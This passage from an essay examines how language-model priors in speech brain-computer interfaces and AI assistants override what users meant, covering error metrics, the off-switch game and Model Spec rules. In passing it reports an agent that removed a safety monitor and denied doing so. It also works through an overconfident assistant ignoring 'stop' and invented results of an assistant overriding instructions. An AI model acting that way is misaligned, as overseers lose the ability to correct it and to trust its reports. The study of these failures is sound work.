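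Sankaran and colleagues defend the language model for its accuracy. Their argument is stronger when the model is correcting errors, since a user has little control over a sentence that comes out as gibberish. Maslen and Rainey's argument is stronger when the system writes ahead of the user, or when the signal is good enough that the model is mainly changing words that were already right.

Maslen and Rainey also separated responsibility for a sentence from ownership of it. In their account, users own a sentence if its content represents them well enough, whatever part they played in producing it. A sentence that the machine largely wrote can therefore be the user's own. But somebody still has to judge whether it represents the user, so the four premises matter again.

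### Finding out what one means

All of this may wrongly assume that the user had a definite message in mind before the AI got involved. People often discover what they mean by trying out words and rejecting them. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents wrote, "I don't always know what I want", and explained that seeing where the AI's version went wrong was part of the thinking. Another felt more ownership of the final work because the AI had failed so badly.

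If a man says he is "annoyed" with his brother, a friend might ask whether he means "hurt", and he might realise that he does. The friend has changed his message, but it would be odd to say that she overwrote it. A device that suggested "hurt" might help him in the same way, and holding him to "annoyed" would only keep him from a better word.

The reply is right about many changed messages, but it works best when the person has something to test the new word against. The man knows how he feels about his brother, so he can tell whether "hurt" fits, and he could have refused the word as easily as he accepted it. A tired eye-typist who takes the first sentence on offer isn't discovering anything. The people in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments are harder to judge. Some of them may have been persuaded by a good argument, as people should be. But the assistant shifted their views more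 than a list of arguments did, and it always pushed in the same direction.

As a precaution, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. That leaves a record of what he meant, and he can still change his mind. This is easy for a professor with a keyboard but slow for someone who types with her eyes, because it would use up the time that the suggestions were meant to save. She might manage a single word. If she had typed "door" before her device offered "Yes, I'd love to!", both she and her friend could have seen that something was missing.

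## How can we measure whether a person's meaning survived?

If a woman types "door" and her device then offers "Yes, I'd love to!", anyone who sees both can tell that the reply has lost some of her meaning. Measuring whether a message survived requires comparing a record of what the person meant with what the machine produced. Studies differ in how they get that record and how they score the difference.

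### Counting wrong words

The usual score is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of replaced, missing and added words, and N is the number of words the person intended. Added words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. Yang and colleagues list error rates above 108% for several decoders for reading.

Suppose a patient says "there is some extra bleeding" and a speech recogniser writes "there is some additional bleeding". One word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%, but the meaning is intact. If it writes "there isn't some extra bleeding", the error rate is also 20%, but her doctor could believe the opposite of what she said. "There's some extra bleeding" keeps her meaning but has an error rate of 40%, because one word has changed and another is missing.

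The reversed sentence comes from *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether error rates reflect clinical risk. The study used patients' remarks from 21 calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock GP consultations. Two clinicians compared 298 faulty machine transcripts with the correct versions and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The word error rate matched their judgements poorly, as did several scores designed to compare meaning.

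The clinicians also disagreed with each other, giving the same rating to 79% of the pairs. Most disagreements were over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. After the clinicians settled their differences, the researchers tuned a language model's instructions to reproduce the agreed ratings. The model matched 90% of them in a test on 50 pairs, but with so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The model also learned to judge errors by what matters to a clinician, so the correct rating for an error that ruined a patient's joke would be "no impact", though the patient might disagree.

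Others have tried to sort errors by seriousness without a clinician. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes Harrington's 2024 attempt to divide wrong words into "minor" and "potentially major". Most fell into the second group, which made the division less useful, and looking at one word at a time missed errors that spanned several. *SMART* (2026) proposes a Semantic Impact Error Rate, which counts only the errors that change the intended meaning in context. This comes much closer to measuring whether the meaning survived, but a person or model still has to decide which errors those are.

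### Comparing meanings with embeddings

An embedding score avoids that decision by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the directions of the two lists. A score of 1 means the directions are identical. Replacing "extra" with "additional" should lower the score very little, since the two words have similar embeddings.

Embedding similarity can be high even when two phrases have opposite meanings. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares three embedding models on short medical phrases. The similarity between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" was 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. The model that gave 0.96 gave only 0.92 to "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer", which mean the same thing. Its score would therefore penalize a harmless change in notation more than a false report of a tumour.

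*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that this kind of similarity depends mainly on topic and largely leaves out negation. Both phrases are about tumours, so they get a high similarity score. The problem also varies between examples. The model that gave the tumour phrases 0.87 gave only 0.56 to "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes", so a developer who tried only the diabetes example might think the score handled negation well.

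This weakness is serious when a language model overwrites a message, because the replacement is usually on the same topic. Suppose a woman tries to say "tell Priya I'm angry about the party" and her decoder prints "let Peter know I'm excited about the party". Yang and colleagues warn that similarity scores may reward a paraphrase even if it changes a name, a relation or a negation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a high score also doesn't show where the information came from, because a strong language model can produce plausible text with little help from the brain recording.

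A matching test can be stricter if its wrong options closely resemble the right one. When a program has to match a decoded sentence to its original among 23 others, the decoded sentence may only need to have the right topic. If the only options are "I can swallow this" and "I can't swallow this", the topic doesn't help, and the decoded sentence has to preserve the difference between "can" and "can't".

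### Counting information in bits

Information measures count how much the output tells a listener who doesn't already know the message. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Brain-computer interface research has long used a formula by Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues for the bits in each selection:

B = log₂ V + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (V − 1))

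V is the number of options, and P is the chance that the device picks the intended one. Multiplying B, the bits per selection, by the number of selections per minute gives bits per minute.

The formula holds only if the user wants every option equally often and errors fall evenly on the wrong options. The decoder that always prints "nurse" meets neither condition. With two options and 95% accuracy, it scores 0.72 bits per word under the formula, but the true figure is zero because a listener learns nothing from a screen that always shows the same word. Without a prior, the decoder is right only 75% of the time and scores 0.19 bits, while the true figure is about 0.04. The formula therefore ranks the two decoders in the wrong order.

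*A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* proposes a replacement called open-vocabulary mutual information, or OVMI:

OVMI = C × I

C is coverage, the chance that a word the person wants to say is in the decoder's vocabulary. I is the information the output carries about words in that vocabulary, taking into account how often people use each one. A very common word carries few bits because a listener could have guessed it.

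The paper illustrates this with a user who may want any of 1,000 equally likely words. One system knows only 50 of the words but always gets them right. Its coverage is 5%, and choosing among 50 words takes 5.64 bits, so it scores 0.28 bits per intended word. Another system knows all 1,000 words but gets half of them wrong. It scores 3.98 bits, although ranking by accuracy alone would put the 50-word system first.

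OVMI can also expose the flaw in the "nurse" decoder. The estimate averages the accuracy for each word, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. The decoder gets "nurse" right 100% of the time and "purse" 0% of the time, an average of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin, so its OVMI is zero. But this works only if a study reports accuracy for each word. Many publish only an overall accuracy or word error rate, and comparisons based on those figures have to assume that errors are spread evenly across words.

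The score also depends on what the user is likely to want to say. Harrell's implant conveyed 93.7% of the available information in its 2024 tests when measured against the vocabulary of film and television subtitles. By the same measure, the implant that Willett and colleagues described conveyed 72.0% with its large vocabulary, but only 6.4% with a 50-word vocabulary. The 50-word version rose to 40.4% when measured against a short list of core words for AAC users.

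Jayalath and Parker Jones report the same measure for their decoder of heard speech. With five recordings of every word, the decoder conveyed 6.4% of the information in subtitle English and 24.3% of that in the AAC list. Since the person was listening, these figures don't measure communication.

OVMI also has gaps, which the paper acknowledges. A word outside the vocabulary counts as lost even if the user could have paraphrased it. The score treats each word separately, so "Prize" counts as much after "he won the Nobel" as it would anywhere else, although it adds almost no information after those words. Bits measure how unexpected a word is, not how much it matters, so a common word like "can't" carries few bits even when someone's safety depends on it.

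### Do unusual messages fail more often?

None of these scores shows whether an error came from the prior. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists the attribution of "who said what" among the new questions language models have raised for speech implants. To answer this one, a researcher has to compare the errors with what the prior predicted.

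Surprisal puts a number on this. It is the negative logarithm of a message's probability before any signal arrives:

surprisal = −log₂ P(message)

A message with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Linguists already use surprisal to study the effort of processing language, following Hale (2001) and Levy (2008). *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (2026) calculates it for whole words, single speech sounds and short slices of audio. Words or sentences are the natural units for measuring overwriting, because language models mostly operate at those levels.

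A researcher can group the intended messages by surprisal and calculate the error rate in each group, with the prior switched on and then off. For the woman who says "nurse" 20 times as often as "purse", the result is very clear:

| Intended word | Surprisal | Errors without the prior | Errors with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" | 0.07 bits | 25% | 0% |
| "Purse" | 4.4 bits | 25% | 100% |

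Testing with the prior switched off matters because unusual words may be harder to decode anyway, which would raise their error rate with or without the prior. Only the extra errors that appear when the prior is on suggest overwriting.

Jayalath and Parker Jones have done part of this. Across the 92 words in their vocabulary, the correlation between a word's accuracy and its probability under the language model was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between accuracy and how often the word appeared in the training data was only 0.09. They calculated both for the combined system, so the figures don't separate the language model's effect from other reasons predictable words might be easier.

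The researcher also has to choose which language model to use to measure surprisal. The decoder's own model shows which messages that decoder is likely to lose. A different model shows whether the decoder loses messages that are unusual for English, and one fitted to the user's past conversations shows whether it loses messages that are unusual for that person. Long sentences have higher surprisal because they contain more words, so it makes sense to compare sentences of similar length.

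### Which way do the errors go?

Another measure is the share of errors in which the output was more probable, under the prior, than the message the person intended. Random errors should make the message sometimes more probable and sometimes less, while overwriting always makes it more probable.

Without a prior, the woman's decoder makes 52.5 errors on average and prints the likelier word, "nurse", in only 2.5 of them (about 5%). With the full prior, it makes 10 errors and prints "nurse" in all of them.

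Not all 10 are overwriting, though, because the signal already favoured "nurse" in 2.5 of them. To separate those cases from the rest, the researcher has to compare the decoder's readings before and after applying the prior, as Zhang and Liu did when they counted repairs and regressions.

Dropped words can distort the result as well. Language models assign higher probability to shorter sentences, so a decoder that only loses words would seem to be overwriting. It's safer to count only errors that replace one word with another.

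### Changing only the prior

Both of these comparisons require the researcher to know what the person meant, but swapping the prior doesn't. The researcher runs the same recording through the decoder twice, with a different prior each time, and counts how often the output changes. If it changes often, the signal wasn't strong enough to determine the message.

Suppose we replace the woman's prior, which favours "nurse" 20 to 1, with one that treats the two words equally. The output changes in the 57.5 attempts out of 210 (27%) where her signal favours "purse". She meant "nurse" in 50 of those, so the swap shows how much the output depends on the prior but not which prior is better. It would also miss any error that both priors share.

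Jayalath and Parker Jones's experiments with different prompts come close to this. The word error rate fell from 55.2% with the bare prompt "Sentence:" to 36.6% with a prompt describing the hospital setting, but the fusion weight also rose from 0.25 to 0.5. A fairer comparison is with the prompt "The following is a sentence from an English passage:", which also had a weight of 0.5. Its error rate was 51.3%, so describing the hospital setting probably accounts for about 15 points of the drop.

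An error rate can also hide changes in the output. The researchers tried a longer hospital prompt that mentioned comfort, personal care and other people. Over all 200 test sentences, the error rate was 40.8% with the longer prompt and 41.0% with the shorter one. The two prompts may still have produced different words in many sentences, with one getting right what the other got wrong. A proper test would report how many words changed and how many of those changes were improvements.

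Surprisal and word error rate are established measures, and researchers often compare a decoder's output under different priors. Three new measures combine these methods: the error rate by surprisal with the prior on and off, the direction of errors, and the share of outputs that change. There is no agreed benchmark for a good or bad result on the new measures, so for now they are most useful for comparing two versions of the same device.

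### Did the person notice, and could they fix it?

An overwritten word does less harm if the user notices it and can correct it. The obvious measures are the share of errors the user notices, the share they fix, the effort each fix takes, and the errors that remain.

The share of errors that users notice is the hardest to measure, because unnoticed errors don't show up in the ratings. In a copy task, and with the user's consent, researchers could occasionally replace a correctly decoded word with a more likely one and see whether the user objects. They should also plant nonsense words and report the two results separately, because a user might catch 95% of the nonsense words but only 40% of the plausible replacements, and a single average would hide the difference.

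Harrell's ratings of his two years at home allow a calculation of the share fixed. Of his 183,060 sentences, 53.3% were right at once, so 46.7% were imperfect. He corrected 12.9% of all the sentences until they were right:

12.9 / 46.7 = 27.6%

He fully corrected about 28% of the sentences that needed it. The other 72%, which made up 33.8% of all his sentences, still contained an error by his own rating.

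Counting words instead of sentences gives a similar answer. Card and colleagues report that he changed 31,557 words. He left roughly 62,000 sentences imperfect, each still containing at least one wrong word, so he changed at most about a third of the wrong words.

His attempts at correction succeeded more often than the 28% suggests. Peracha and colleagues found that between 40% and 59% of them succeeded, depending on the version of the screen. If those rates are typical of the whole period, he tried to correct between 47% and 69% of the imperfect sentences and left the rest alone.

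The 28% figure also leaves out messages he got across by repeating them. If a sentence failed and he repeated it successfully, the records contain one uncorrected sentence and one correct one, although nothing was lost. The figure includes the months before day 227, when he had no correction screen. For both reasons, it makes his control over his words look worse than it was.

Unnoticed errors would inflate the 28%, the share of imperfect sentences he fixed. If 10% of the sentences he marked as correct at once contained a wrong word he had missed, that share would drop to about 25%. The percentage would barely change, but nearly 10,000 sentences would have gone out with an error he didn't know about. Nobody has separated the overwritten words from the other errors, so we can't tell from the 28% whether he fixed overwritten words more or less often than nonsense.

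Effort should be measured separately. Dividing the average time per attempted correction by the share of attempts that succeeded gives the average time needed to fully correct one sentence. This rose from about 48 seconds with the earliest screen that Peracha and colleagues tested to 105 with the latest, though the latest screen also let the user correct more sentences, including harder ones.

A good correction tool must also let the user enter words that have little or no probability in the decoder's language model, such as a surname, a dialect word or an insult. Researchers could test this with a list of such words, measuring how many the user can enter and how long each one takes. Harrell has an on-screen keyboard and a spelling mode in which he attempts to say letters instead of words, so he can probably enter nearly any word, though some would take him a long time.

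### How do we know what the person meant?

Most of these measures require a record of the intended message. There are several ways to get one, and each is likely to introduce different errors.

With prompted messages, researchers know exactly which words the user is trying to say. They can make the messages as unusual as they like, but rarely do. Harrell's regular tests had 50 to 200 sentences. If 1% of words are very rare, a test of 200 ten-word sentences will include only 20 of them. If a device gets 10 of those wrong, its true error rate on rare words could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A better test would include many more unusual sentences, and researchers would report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate. Even this test would use sentences that researchers chose rather than ones the user wanted to say.

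A message the person records privately beforehand is their own. They could type it on a slower device with predictions switched off and hide it from the decoder, so that the decoder's language model can't use it as context. But Harrell types only 6.3 words a minute with his head-controlled mouse, so a sentence of average length would take him about 1 minute 40 seconds to write down and about 11 seconds to say. People will only do this for messages worth planning, which excludes most jokes and interruptions. Writing something down may also commit them to it, which is why Jakesch and colleagues asked about earlier opinions only at the end.

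A recording made separately is also limited because nobody tells a story in the same words twice. Tang and colleagues could therefore check only the gist of the stories their participants told silently.

Asking people afterwards what they meant works for spontaneous speech, but memory fades, and the words on the screen may replace the ones they remember. Researchers also tend to ask about sentences that look wrong, and overwritten sentences often look fine. Picking sentences at random would solve that, as long as the sample includes ones the user has marked as correct. If Harrell checked 300 randomly chosen sentences that he had marked as correct and found no errors, the true error rate among such sentences would probably be below 1%. It would be best to ask him soon after he spoke, and to have him restate the message before he saw the decoded text again.

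The last approach is to ask questions with known answers. Tang and colleagues had people read text decoded from someone who had listened to a story, then answer questions about the story. Yang and colleagues value this kind of test because it measures what a reader understands. An implant user could describe, in their own words, a picture that neither the listener nor the device has seen, much as in the authorship tests of facilitated communication. The listener's answers to questions about the picture would show whether the listener understood what the user meant.

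Listeners can guess, though. If the picture shows a birthday party, most people will say there was a cake. Some listeners should answer without seeing the decoded text, to show how often guesses are right, and the pictures should contain unexpected things, such as a goat among the guests. Even then, the method only covers facts that somebody else can check, so it can't show whether an apology came out as sincere as the user meant.

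A team could combine these methods, using unusual prompts to find out what the prior does, random checks to estimate what the user misses, and picture descriptions to test whether the person's meaning survived. The table lists what each measure would add.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and added words | How much each error matters | Established |
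| Embedding similarity | Changes of topic | Many changed names and negations | Established |
| Ratings of impact | Errors that mislead a listener | Losses that matter only to the speaker | In use, but raters disagree |
| OVMI | Small vocabularies and, with accuracy for each word, words that never come out | Context, paraphrase and importance | Proposed in 2026 |
| Error rate by surprisal, prior on and off | Loss of unusual messages | Common words with high stakes, such as "can't" | New combination |
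| Share of errors towards likelier messages | Errors that all lean one way | Whether the signal was already wrong | New combination |
| Share of outputs that change with the prior | Dependence on the prior, even in free use | Errors that both priors share | New combination |
| Share of errors noticed | Plausible errors that users overlook | Whether they could fix them | Needs planted errors or random checks |
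| Share fixed and time per fix | The cost of getting a message right | Unnoticed errors and spoken repeats | Partly reported for Harrell |
| Share of excluded words the user can enter | Messages that the tools can't express | Whether the user has time to enter them | New combination |

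## How would these measures work on an AI assistant that follows instructions?

Most of these measures compare a machine's output with the words a person intended. Someone who asks an AI assistant to book a train has no intended output in that sense. She wants a ticket that suits her but has described only some of her preferences, so the assistant has to guess the rest. Devices that help people steer a cursor or a robotic arm with their brain signals make a simpler guess, using the start of a movement to predict where the person wants it to end.

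### Guessing where a movement is going

In shared control, a machine combines the user's signal with its own information, such as a camera image, and does part of the steering. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes several levels of shared control, from a device that only passes sensor readings to the user to one that is partly autonomous. Designers have mainly used shared control for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and navigation. The prior in those cases, that people don't want to hit walls, is rarely wrong.

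Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, built helpers that guess more than that. Participants controlled a cursor or a robotic arm through scalp recordings, while an AI "copilot" inferred their goal and helped them reach it. In the cursor task, a participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times their rate without the copilot. The same participant could move blocks around a table with the arm only when the copilot helped. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a run with four blocks.

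The researchers chose the blocks and their destinations at random, so the copilot couldn't have known in advance which block to pick up. If it had ignored the brain signal and guessed among four blocks, it would have started with the right one only a quarter of the time.

But the goal was always a block. Suppose the user has dropped a pill between two blocks and wants to reach for it. If the copilot expects only blocks, the pill has a prior of zero, like a word outside Metzger and colleagues' 1,152-word list. One simple way to share the steering is to average the two directions:

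movement = (1 − s) × user's direction + s × copilot's direction

Here s is the copilot's share of control. If the user steers right, towards the pill, and the copilot steers left with equal force, towards a block, the arm moves right at 40% of full speed when s is 0.3. When s is 0.6, it moves left at 20% of full speed, however clearly the user signals. This made-up scheme is simpler than the one Lee and colleagues used. Their tasks don't show how their copilots would treat an unexpected goal.

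The user of an arm has one advantage over the user of a speech implant because she can see the arm drifting and push back before it goes far. That works only if the copilot treats her push as a sign of what she wants rather than as noise.

In the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Lee expects copilots built on more general models to infer a much wider range of intentions. That range should include the pill. The models could also bring in expectations about what people usually do with pills, cups and blocks, so the copilot would rate an unusual goal as possible but unlikely, as "purse" was.

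*Human intention inference with a large language model can enhance brain-computer interface control* describes a small test of a system that used a language model to infer which social-media posts people wanted to select, based on their brain signals, their eye movements and what was on the screen. It was right 79% of the time on average, counting only the 11 of 20 participants whose brain signals responded. The screen context and the model's background knowledge were both critical to its accuracy. The signal-removal test is therefore especially useful here, because a model that knows which posts people usually open could do well on those posts and badly on ones they rarely open.

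Users judge these systems by more than accuracy. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which users could specify a goal and leave robots to plan the movements. This lowered the users' workload without reducing accuracy. But *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which people preferred more control, even though a highly autonomous system could outperform them.

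### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An assistant's errors come mainly from what the person left out, and people leave out a lot.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the missing parts arrive later. The researchers split complete instructions from standard tests into smaller pieces that together contained the same information, and a simulated user revealed the pieces during a conversation. For example, a user might first ask for a program that sorts names, then add that it should sort by surname, then that blank entries go last. The language models scored 90% on average when they got the whole instruction at the start and 65% when they got it in pieces.

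The models often filled the gaps with assumptions, gave a finished answer too early and then relied on it even when later pieces contradicted it. According to the paper, models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". A decoder that misreads "purse" as "nurse" and then expects a broken hip has a similar problem, because it also treats its own guess as evidence.

The models were also given all the pieces in one message, and they did nearly as well as with the original wording. So splitting up the text did little harm in itself, and the trouble came from answering before all of it had arrived. Not all of the 25-point drop is overwriting, though, because a model can also lose track of a requirement in a long conversation without replacing it with a more common one. Separating the two would require checking whether the early guess was the common choice and whether it was still there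 at the end.

Laban and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the 65% may not apply to current ones. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a newer set of OpenAI tests as measuring how well models follow the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI still wrote that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The 2025 version contained the same admission, so we can't tell from it how much has changed.

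A model could avoid many early mistakes by asking what the person meant. In 2024 Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared language models with people in the same conversations and found that the models took fewer steps, such as asking clarifying questions, to establish that they had understood. Training on the answers people preferred reduced these steps further. A likely reason is that a person comparing two replies sees an answer in one and only a question in the other. If the answer happens to suit that person, training rewards the model for guessing.

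### When a machine has a reason to ask

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of this situation that is now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine both act and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, and only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a prior over what the person might want and updates it by watching what the person does, so an instruction is one more piece of behaviour to learn from.

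In a follow-up, *The Off-Switch Game*, the machine can act at once or first give the person a chance to stop it. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the machine doesn't know, and let doing nothing be worth 0. A machine that decides alone can expect at best max(E[U], 0), where E means the average over everything it considers possible. If the person decides, it can expect E[max(U, 0)], because she will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. The second is never smaller:

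E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The two sides are equal when the machine is certain that the action is good or certain that it is bad. It then gains nothing by consulting her, and if asking has any downside, it will prefer not to ask. The result also assumes that she judges correctly. If she often stops good actions by mistake, the machine has less reason to let her decide.

OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Suppose deleting them is worth 10 points to her if that is what she wanted and −100 if she only wanted them sorted, and a question costs her 1 point. If the assistant thinks there is a probability p that she wants them deleted, the expected values are:

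delete at once = 10p − 100(1 − p)

ask first = 10p − 1

Asking is better whenever the chance that she wants to keep the files is above 1%. At p = 90%, deleting at once is worth −1 and asking is worth 8, so the assistant asks. At p = 99.9%, deleting is worth 9.89 and asking is worth 8.99, so it deletes. If the correct figure is 90% but the assistant believes it is 99.9%, it deletes the files, which leaves her 9 points worse off on average than if it had asked.

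Overconfidence can also make the assistant ignore her when she objects. Suppose she says "stop" 90% of the time when she doesn't want the files deleted, and 2% of the time, by accident, when she does. She is then 45 times as likely to say "stop" if she wants to keep the files as if she wants them deleted.

| Belief that she wants the files deleted | First move | Belief after "stop" | Value of carrying on |
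|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Asks | 17% | −82 |
| 99.9% | Deletes | 96% | +5 |

Both assistants apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence, but they act differently. The first stops if it hears "stop" at any point. The second concludes that she has probably made a mistake and calculates that it should keep deleting.

The problem is even worse if the machine's prior leaves out what she wants, as with the pill. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that errors in a machine's model of human goals can remove its incentive to obey a command to shut down.

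Commercial assistants don't calculate odds like these before each action. Developers train them on examples and feedback, so an assistance game describes what a good assistant should do, rather than how existing ones work. It also explains why a developer might want a rule about stopping that applies regardless of what the assistant believes the user wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version of the Model Spec has a new section of this kind, which requires models to support correction and shutdown.

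### What developers tell their models

The 2025 version of the Spec also explicitly stated a prior. When an instruction was ambiguous, the model was to assume the user had goals "similar to an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. OpenAI added that this assumption must never override instructions. The assumption is a sensible default for most gaps, but someone whose wishes differ from the average has to spell out more of them, like the woman whose brother hates jokes about his first marriage.

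The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the document. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand what people intend and value. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of that, but not the only evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants.

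Mowshowitz quotes passages that describe two opposite failures. A model that only follows instructions literally is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of her regret as a decision she has already made.

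KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists several more specific rules. Preferences the model infers from context must never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority. A request made once doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it has concluded. If something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

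*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that Anthropic's model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Abdulhai and colleagues found this kind of unrequested change in AI rewriting. The model should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

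The same document gives unusual instructions from businesses the benefit of the doubt. An airline might tell the model not to discuss the weather, which looks odd but makes sense because customers could take a remark about the weather as a forecast of delays. Askell and colleagues want the model to assume there is a plausible reason even if it can't think of one, as a new employee would. This helps protect against overwriting, because the model doesn't have to find an instruction likely before following it. The model should give less benefit of the doubt to instructions that could cause more harm.

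These rules share a weakness, because the model will only ask if it notices that it might be wrong. The assistant that is 99.9% sure about the desktop sees no ambiguity, so it could follow the rule about genuine ambiguity and still delete the files. The rule that explicit instructions come first is more reliable, but it doesn't help here either, since "clean up" doesn't say whether to delete or sort. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The example of changed bank details is arguably one of these, because such changes are a well-known sign of fraud.

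### A test with pairs of instructions

Researchers could test whether an assistant overwrites what the user meant by giving it instructions that differ in only one requirement. For example, the instruction could be "Book me a train from London to Edinburgh on Friday morning", followed by either "Take the fastest one" or "Take the slowest one". The second request is unusual but reasonable for someone who likes looking out of the window or has a long report to read. A third version with neither requirement would show what the assistant does by default.

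The assistant would work with an imitation booking site, so that no mistake costs anyone a ticket. These are invented results for 200 runs of each version:

| Last sentence | Fast train booked | Slow train booked | Asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 4 | 10 |
| "Take the fastest one" | 198 | 0 | 2 |
| "Take the slowest one" | 20 | 150 | 30 |

The assistant obeys "fastest" 99% of the time, but it books a fast train 93% of the time when nobody mentions speed, so that result is weak evidence that it follows instructions. This is why the test needs the third version, which serves the same purpose as feeding noise to a brain decoder. "Slowest" raises the share of slow trains from 2% to 75%, so the assistant clearly uses the sentence. In 20 of the 200 runs, though, it overwrites the instruction and books the fast train anyway.

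The default runs also show which requirements count as unusual. The assistant books a slow train unprompted in 4 out of 200 runs, which gives that requirement a surprisal of about 5.6 bits. A test needs many requirements with similarly high surprisal, on many topics, because a single pair would measure only how an assistant handles train bookings.

The next measure is whether the assistant flags the change. An assistant that books the fast train and writes "I assumed you meant the fastest" has departed from the instruction, but the user can see the mistake and correct it. If 5 of the 20 wrong bookings come with such a note, the user may not find out about the other 15 until she is on the platform. Researchers should check the note against the booking record, since an assistant's account of its own actions can be false. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and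 then denied it.

To measure correction, a simulated user replies "No, I want the slowest train", and the researchers count the turns until the right ticket appears. They should stop after perhaps five turns and report the failures separately, because averaging only the successful cases would leave out the worst ones. The user could then ask for a return ticket on the same terms, to see whether the assistant chooses the fast train again. The researchers could also try the full request in a fresh conversation, since Laban and colleagues' results suggest that this may work better than correcting a confused assistant again.

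In the invented results, the assistant asks a question in 15% of the "slowest" runs and 1% of the "fastest" runs. As with "purse", the person with the unusual request has to make more effort. A single question is worth answering to avoid buying the wrong non-refundable ticket, but answering one for every detail would be tiresome.

An assistant that took every word literally would score perfectly on these measures, so the test also needs requests that probably contain a mistake. Suppose the user asks for the slowest train, which arrives at four, but has said that she must be at a wedding by noon. The assistant should ask her about the conflict. The 2025 Model Spec covers a user who forgets a "not", and OpenAI wanted the model to seek confirmation in such cases before doing anything with serious consequences. Asking is right whether an odd request is a slip or a preference, because the assistant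 can't tell which it is.

According to KIberblick, OpenAI doesn't want users ever to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Researchers could run each request with the assistant's memory on and then off, and count how often the result changes, much as they could swap the language model in a speech decoder. Memory is most likely to distort a request that departs from the user's habits, such as when someone who has booked ten fast trains in a row asks for a slow one.

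Researchers can switch off the language model in many speech implants, but this measure doesn't transfer to an assistant, which uses the same network to read the instruction and to guess what is missing. There is no separate prior to remove and no fusion weight to turn down. Leaving out a sentence or clearing the memory changes the information available to the network, but not its general expectations about people.

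### Following the words or serving the purpose

A woman who asks an assistant to book the slowest train to Edinburgh might want a scenic journey. The slowest route might include a six-hour wait at a station in the middle of the night. An assistant that booked it would have followed her words, but she would be angry. The paired test would mark this booking as correct unless its designers had written down in advance why she wanted a slow train. In real use, nobody writes that down, and she may not be sure of her purpose herself until she sees the options. This makes it much harder to check whether an assistant served a person's purpose than whether it followed their words.

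Harrell's finished sentences say what he wants to say, so a perfect decoder would add nothing. But an instruction to an assistant is almost always incomplete, and the assistant's job includes filling the gaps. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a trip doesn't specify the seat, the platform or the length of each connection, and if she had to settle all of these, she might as well book the trip herself. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that constant requests for confirmation can train people to approve everything automatically, which would make their approval worthless as evidence of what they want.

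An assistant doesn't fail just by using its prior. In the runs with no last sentence, the booking comes entirely from the prior, and most users would be happy with it.

People who find writing difficult have the most to gain from an assistant that can act on a short request. A woman who types with her eyes at ten words a minute needs about 18 seconds for "train Edinburgh Friday" and six minutes for a 60-word description of exactly what she wants. But wrong guesses also hurt her the most, because correcting them is slow and she is more likely than others to accept a ticket she didn't want.

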